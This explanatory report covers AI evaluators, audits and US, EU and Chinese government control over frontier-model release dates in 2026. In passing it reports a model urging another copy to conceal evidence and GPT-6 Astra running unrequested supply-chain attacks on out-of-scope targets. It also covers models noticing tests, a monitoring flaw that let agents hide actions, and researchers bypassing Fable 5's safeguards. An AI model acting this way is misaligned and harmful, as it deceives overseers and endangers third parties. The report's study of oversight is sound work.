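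METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and told METR about incidents that included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence, which suggests that its monitoring catches this kind of behavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether that has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

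### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

Government testers face many of the same limits. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final launch candidates, to UK AISI, its American counterpart and several private testers. Early versions give testers more time, but they may behave differently from the model that customers receive.

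In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reports the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software or services the victim relies on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of simulated runs, against targets outside its assignment and without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

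In OpenAI's internal test of a similar fault, Astra, unlike Sol, had never exceeded its authority. The scenarios differed, so both results may be accurate. But a company that looked only at its own test could easily have believed it had solved the problem.

UK AISI's findings became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but customers and other governments could not consider them before the launch.

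### How much should anyone trust an audit?

An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its computers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. The authors recommend this as the minimum for frontier AI.
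- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. Nobody can yet do this, for technical and organisational reasons.
- At AAL-4, which is also out of reach for now, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

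The level measures the strength of the evidence, so a report at a high level could still find that a model is dangerous. The level also shows how little a clean report from a current audit can rule out, since a company that wanted to mislead its auditors might still succeed.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, and releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews. GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed where its predecessor had passed, supports their case. But Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, so auditors who start again at every release would need to work quickly to avoid causing delays.

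The paper's summary ends with eight recommendations, none of which would give an auditor a veto over a release. To improve the quality of audits, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent checks on auditors' work, and policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of listed American companies. An accreditation scheme and legal protection for good-faith auditors would help the profession grow. To create demand for audits, governments would clarify which AI risks insurers may exclude and include audits in public purchasing rules. The last two recommendations call for research and early trials to make the upper levels possible.

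Several of the paper's almost 50 authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other AI evaluation organisations, which would gain work if its recommendations were adopted. Their expertise also comes from working there, and the paper recommends strict rules on conflicts of interest.

### Anthropic lets METR in

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished products. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR embedded access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

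Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's evaluators as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

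On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows how much those redactions can matter. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

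METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. McCandlish accepts this drawback. He argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

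METR also disputed how Anthropic had applied its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

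Anthropic told investors it had postponed a training run ten days before METR published, so the delay can't be credited to the publication. METR's researchers had been at the company since August and may have influenced the decision privately, but nobody outside knows whether they did.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI had already let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack before Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, and six days in total after two further invitations. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key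 details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

A separate pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, went better. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this. Outside scrutiny apparently made the company safer without any postponement. The public got only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

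On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

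The work done so far, and the work under way, varies a great deal in scale.

| Company and start date | Evaluators | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One from METR | 3 weeks | Part of its agent monitoring |
| OpenAI, July | Three from METR and Redwood | 6 days on site | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, July | One each from METR and Redwood | 3 weeks | Agent monitoring |
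| Anthropic, August | METR, about 2.5 full-time staff | 11 weeks | Speed of AI research |
| Anthropic, October | Six from METR | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI, November | Six from Apollo Research | 4 months | Models subverting their developers |
| OpenAI, December | A team from Transluce | 6 weeks | Quality of alignment tests |

Critics quickly objected that this was not what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would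 discourage most employees with something awkward to say.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, recalls outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all. Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main reason for having embedded evaluators.

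The critics are right about the gap. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The evaluators did win one useful right, to explain publicly what they could not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of its agreement. In another article, Mowshowitz suggests a less sinister reason for the retreat at both companies, which is that even a developer with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect.

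### What a bank supervisor has that METR lacks

Anthropic and Amodei both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners inside large banks, who work under similar conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to the bank's systems. Some senior American examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

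Bank examiners have very different powers from independent evaluators at an AI company. A bank cannot choose its examiner, limit the visit to six weeks or withhold records because they are commercially sensitive. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of practice, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

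Bank supervisors can also restrict growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its risk management, and the cap lasted seven years. A similar rule for AI might forbid a company to train a larger model until it had fixed its monitoring, but METR can only recommend such a restriction.

Regulators with legal power may not use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Those warnings were confidential, as supervisory findings usually are, so depositors could not react to them. METR, by contrast, cannot give orders but has some freedom to publish.

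### Moving a date without a veto

An evaluator's most obvious way to influence a release date is to publish its findings. An unfavorable report can alarm customers, investors, employees and officials, and a company may delay a model to avoid one. The record in 2026 is discouraging. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next month. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

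Published findings also can't affect a release date if they come out after the release. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found something alarming in a model awaiting release, it could not warn the public until after the release.

Transluce may, however, take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, and OpenAI has given it authority to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. Of these arrangements, this one comes closest to letting an outside finding delay a release, though the committee is free to disagree with the evaluator.

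A contract could give evaluators a more direct way to delay a release. A developer could promise not to release a model until an evaluator had finished its work, or to wait 30 days if the evaluator reported a serious problem. The promise would bind the developer even if the finding was inconvenient, provided that the evaluator was willing to sue. None of the terms published by Anthropic or OpenAI contains such a promise. Transluce plans a second assessment in early 2027, which will examine how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions.

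Insurers and large buyers can set their own conditions. An insurer could refuse to cover a model that has not had an AAL-2 audit, and a government could refuse to buy it. Brundage and colleagues recommend such requirements for public procurement, with the strictest for health and defence. A developer could still release its model to everybody else, so these conditions work best on companies that depend on cautious customers and would have little effect on a company that gives away its model's weights.

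The remaining option is a law that requires an evaluator's approval before release. This would give the evaluator nearly the power to block a release, and a disagreement over how to score cheating could decide whether a product reaches the market.

### What the audit laws require

The American states that have legislated so far have stopped well short of that. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. At the rate Anthropic released new versions of Fable in 2026, one annual audit would cover about five versions, most of them already on sale. The audit could still affect later release dates indirectly, because a company would expect the auditor to find out if it skipped a promised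 test.

A compliance audit only checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer that fears failing the audit has a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the Illinois law and a similar one in New York to California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. The paper argues that California now needs more people who can check that evidence. The 2025 draft of another California bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to register with the state and gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models.

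Under both drafts, a developer could release a model without a certificate. But SB 813 offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, so a company that valued this protection would have had a reason to wait for its certificate before releasing a model.

### Who pays, and who does the work?

Karpf's objection about inspectors who depend on a company's money applies less to METR, which relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts free model access and tokens, the units of text used to meter model use. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and equipment.

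Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more exposed to conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. There is a similar doubt about Goodfire's independence from OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

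Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their ties to the companies they audit, and companies to accept standard terms, so that no company can shop around for a lenient auditor. AI evaluation could also borrow from bank supervision. Fees from US national banks fund their main regulator, but the banks must pay and cannot take their money elsewhere. A compulsory levy on AI developers would work the same way if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators.

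Money alone won't quickly produce enough evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to draw evaluators away from pre-release testing, because so few organisations can do either. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. That could help a great deal, but the largest evaluator would then have commercial ties to a developer. Standard contracts would save some time, and AI agents could help by reading more documents than people can, if their work becomes more reliable than it was in the Hugging Face investigation. If a law required approval before enough evaluators existed, models would wait in a queue, and the delay would depend more on staffing than on how dangerous each model was.

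### Short tests and models that notice them

A test lasting days or weeks may miss an ability that takes months to discover. Giving evaluators early versions of a model helps, as does arranging contracts and computers before the model is ready. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead of occasional visits, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Quarterly reports may still be too slow for companies that release a new version every two or three months, so a serious finding would need a faster path to the board.

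More time does not help evaluators if a model behaves well because it suspects a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. One remedy is to study how models behave outside tests. Apollo will look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and METR will search the records of a real training run. Both studies need access that an API cannot provide, which is the best argument for holding companies to the promise of employee-like access.

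Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought for signs that it has noticed the test. This works only while the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may just stop writing it down. Apollo plans to test whether a model's reasoning about subversion is detectable. If it isn't, passing any of these evaluations would be much weaker evidence that a model is ready for release.

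## How does a government affect release dates without the power to refuse?

No American law in 2026 required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In June, however, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to offer its next model only to selected customers at first. The strongest tool it used was an export control law, though it also had a testing programme and a new voluntary process.

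### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests models only when their developers agree. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements allow tests both before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none.

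CAISI cannot order a delay. But its tests tell the government which models to worry about, and other departments have powers that CAISI lacks.

The May agreements were a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) points out. Claude Mythos Preview seems to have prompted much of the change. Around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to that model, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were also considering Pentagon safety tests for any model used by federal, state or local government.

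In the week that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a directive that curbed CAISI's work. The executive order Trump had signed a week earlier gave the main technical decision to an intelligence agency rather than to CAISI.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* weeks after postponing an earlier draft (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The order gives officials 60 days to set up a process for what it calls "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Officials share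 their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is over the threshold but not where the threshold is.

A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the public comes after those partners, though several news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government the full 30 days. If the partners then get 13 days, as Google's cyber defenders did with Gemini 4 Carbon, the public has to wait six weeks, until 13 April. That is almost as long as the median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index.

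The government's window reportedly changed during drafting from 90 days to 14, back to 90 and finally to 30. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and has no minimum. If testers found a serious flaw on day 29, the developer could still release the model on day 31.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Their choice could matter as much as the length of the window, since it determines which hospitals, banks and power companies can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Without such repairs, early access would do little except delay access for everyone else.

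Law firms quickly noticed that a voluntary process could still affect release schedules. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, participation might become an industry norm. Once most leading developers take part, a company that stays out may have to explain its absence to customers as well as officials.

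### What the ban on licensing leaves out

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader than it is. The clause stops officials from using the new process as a legal basis for licensing, but it leaves their existing powers intact, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that other laws give government departments.

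Ropes & Gray (2026) describe the order as "voluntary in form" but point to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's benchmark and a government-managed review window. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used its powers under a different law.

### Who took Fable 5 off the market?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter barring any foreign national from using either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

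The Commerce Department caused the suspension, and Anthropic extended it to Americans because it saw no other way to comply. Amazon researchers had triggered the suspension by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings alarmed the administration.

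It is much less clear whether they justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models. If that is right, the government removed Fable for something that anyone could already do with a cheaper model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but the government has not published its own account.

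The government's caution was easier to defend on the first evening than two weeks later. Officials had just learned of a way past the safeguards on a three-day-old model and could not be sure there were no others. Cutting off access was reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

Anthropic had also worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers before the launch, and together they had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. This early government access did not protect the release date. Amazon's researchers found something the earlier testers had missed or considered minor, and nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warns that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model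 deployments".

### How the suspension ended

Officials relaxed the restrictions in stages. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

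As part of the settlement, Anthropic adopted a stricter filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its own staff with testing, and computing power for government research. Although the dispute was over a model already on sale, it may lead to officials seeing future models sooner.

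Trump signed an order promising not to create a system of approvals. Four weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### OpenAI and the approved customers

With Fable still offline, Sam Altman told his staff on Wednesday 24 June that the government wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before anyone else. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of discussions with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan calls it the first time the US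 government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 15 days after Altman spoke to his staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so the request may have delayed the release by less than 15 days. The new framework did not yet exist, and the approval of individual customers went further than the June order, which has developers and officials choose trusted partners together but does not give officials a veto over each customer.

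*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes OpenAI's restrictions as a request. But OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose its best product overnight. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Anthropic had been asked to withdraw Fable voluntarily and had resisted. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect an order if it also refused.

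### What makes a request hard to refuse

Export law gives the government its fastest way to punish a refusal. The directive to Anthropic probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. The directive's ban covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

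An export rule can work almost like a recall because AI companies serve customers everywhere through the same system, so the department did not need to forbid sales to Americans. A chipmaker that loses one Chinese buyer can keep selling to everyone else, but an AI company that must exclude foreigners has to verify every user's nationality or switch the model off. It must also keep the model away from many of its own engineers.

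The government is also a large customer. Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts in the summer of 2026, according to Bove. An agency can decline to buy a model for many reasons without a special AI law. Trump had already used this power in July 2025, when he barred federal agencies from using models he considered ideologically biased. The Pentagon tests that officials discussed in May would have worked the same way, since developers would have had to take them to sell to the government.

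In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such designations are meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, but they can also deter defence contractors from using the supplier's products. The Pentagon cited national security, but Bove traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The dispute was not about a release date, but the designation showed other developers that a disagreement with one department could damage their wider business.

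It also made the Fable directive harder to interpret. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of the earlier quarrel. Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do the same things would fit that suspicion, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that Amazon had sent officials a report about Fable and not about GPT-5.5. The Commerce Department could settle the matter by explaining what the threat was and whether other models posed it too.

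Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Bove argues that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the listing, and that investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off at any time. Any developer that needs outside money would face the same pressure, even one with no government contracts.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials refused to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, the White House went through it with industry representatives. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reports that only participating companies would get the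 details. It was unclear whether allied governments could count as trusted partners.

On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not published the framework, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. The executive order did not require publication.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train their models to fail them to avoid the designation, and attackers could see which abilities worry the NSA most. These risks don't explain why the procedure should also be secret, since a company could safely know how long the government usually takes, who chooses the partners and what happens when the two sides disagree. Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports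 that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling".

More than two dozen organisations made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They included groups that rarely agree, such as the libertarian Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security reasons. It wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public because they amount to a "power to deny or restrict access". It also warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

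The evidence that small companies were shut out is mixed. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded from the August discussions, but Forlini's sources mention "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting. Both could be true if the White House invited only a few. A developer that wasn't there has to plan a release without knowing whether its model might qualify or what the government would want, while a large company with staff in Washington can find out by asking.

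Secrecy is a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, because they cannot switch a model off if the government objects after publication. Axios reports that participants in the August meetings discussed open models, but no details have emerged.

The secrecy also makes the framework hard to evaluate. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 all came out after August, but outsiders have little way of telling whether the framework changed any of their release dates, because a three-week wait for the NSA would look like part of an ordinary development schedule.

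### Speed against accountability

The main advantage of informal pressure is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, and Congress would barely have scheduled a hearing by then. Officials could also adjust the restrictions as they learned more, and they let American defenders use Mythos 5 again before deciding about everyone else. A statute with fixed categories might have forced them to either ban the model completely or leave it unrestricted.

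The delays were also short. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and the public waited 15 days for GPT-5.6 after the request became known inside OpenAI. If either model had contained a serious flaw, two weeks of testing and repair would have been worth the delay.

But the government could act quickly partly because it did not have to justify itself. The letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the danger, so the company had to work out which report had prompted the letter and lost some of the time it could have spent fixing the problem. Outsiders can't judge whether officials made a reasonable decision on poor information or overreacted to a minor flaw, so future officials can learn little from the case.

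A company that disagrees also has almost no legal recourse. A court can't overturn a request that the company has accepted, because it isn't a legal decision. Under section 5(c), the June order gives nobody any right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue over a review that ran past 30 days. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than the 18 days it took Anthropic to negotiate.

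Negotiation favors companies that are on good terms with the administration, and each company has to guess what its rivals have agreed to. Any effect on the race between them is also weaker without a common rule. Anthropic, for example, lost sales for 18 days while its competitors' models stayed available. A private request to a single developer therefore has much the same limits as one company's restraint in Gan's model.

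Informal pressure therefore works best in an emergency, when officials have a specific reason to worry about one model and a delay of a few weeks would help. It is poorly suited to reviewing every new model, because negotiating each release customer by customer, as with Google's four Gemini 4 releases, would have occupied a great many officials. After going through the process, Anthropic asked for a clear and transparent law giving the government the power to block unsafe models.

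### Autumn 2026

The administration instead continued to rely on cooperation. On 4 October, five days after the White House Accord was signed, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. The senior officials who lead it are to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force's study of AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

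The Force held its first meeting in late October. One of its tasks is to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman and one of the Force's vice chairs, is investigating several leading AI companies and can compel their executives to testify and hand over documents. A company that receives a friendly request from the Force will know that Ferguson has these powers.

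On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the Accord and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. None of these milestones concerns release dates. The first board reviews are due only a day or so before the Force's own report, so the Force will have almost no time to learn from them.

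## What would a legal power to delay or block a release look like?

The European Union and China already have laws that can keep a frontier model from the public. The EU lets a company launch a model without prior approval but can order it off the market later, whereas in China a company must wait for the authorities to clear a chatbot before opening it to the public. State laws in the US mostly make companies publish information, while federal proposals range from a compulsory test with no pass mark to a permanent ban on the most capable systems.

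### Europe can withdraw a model after launch

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

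The developer can release a model without waiting for permission. The Commission can ask for documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. If the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to improve its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

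The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and none of the year's best-documented delays came from them.

The Act may still affect launch dates through its reporting requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, but Meta refused to sign it. Signatories send the Commission a report on a new model's risks by the day it goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they consider its risks acceptable. A company that hasn't finished assessing a model therefore has a legal reason to wait, but the company itself makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

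European privacy regulators have moved faster. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored access four weeks later after making changes. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain that month but did not offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish regulator complained that Google had given it too little information. In both cases people elsewhere could still use the product, so the regulators mainly affected when Europeans could use it.

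### China approves public services

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a provincial office examines the model before the national office does, and the company can't launch the service until both are satisfied.

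A 2024 technical standard shows what regulators look for. The developer needs a set of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Many of the prohibited answers are political, and the standard barely covers whether a model can hack into a bank.

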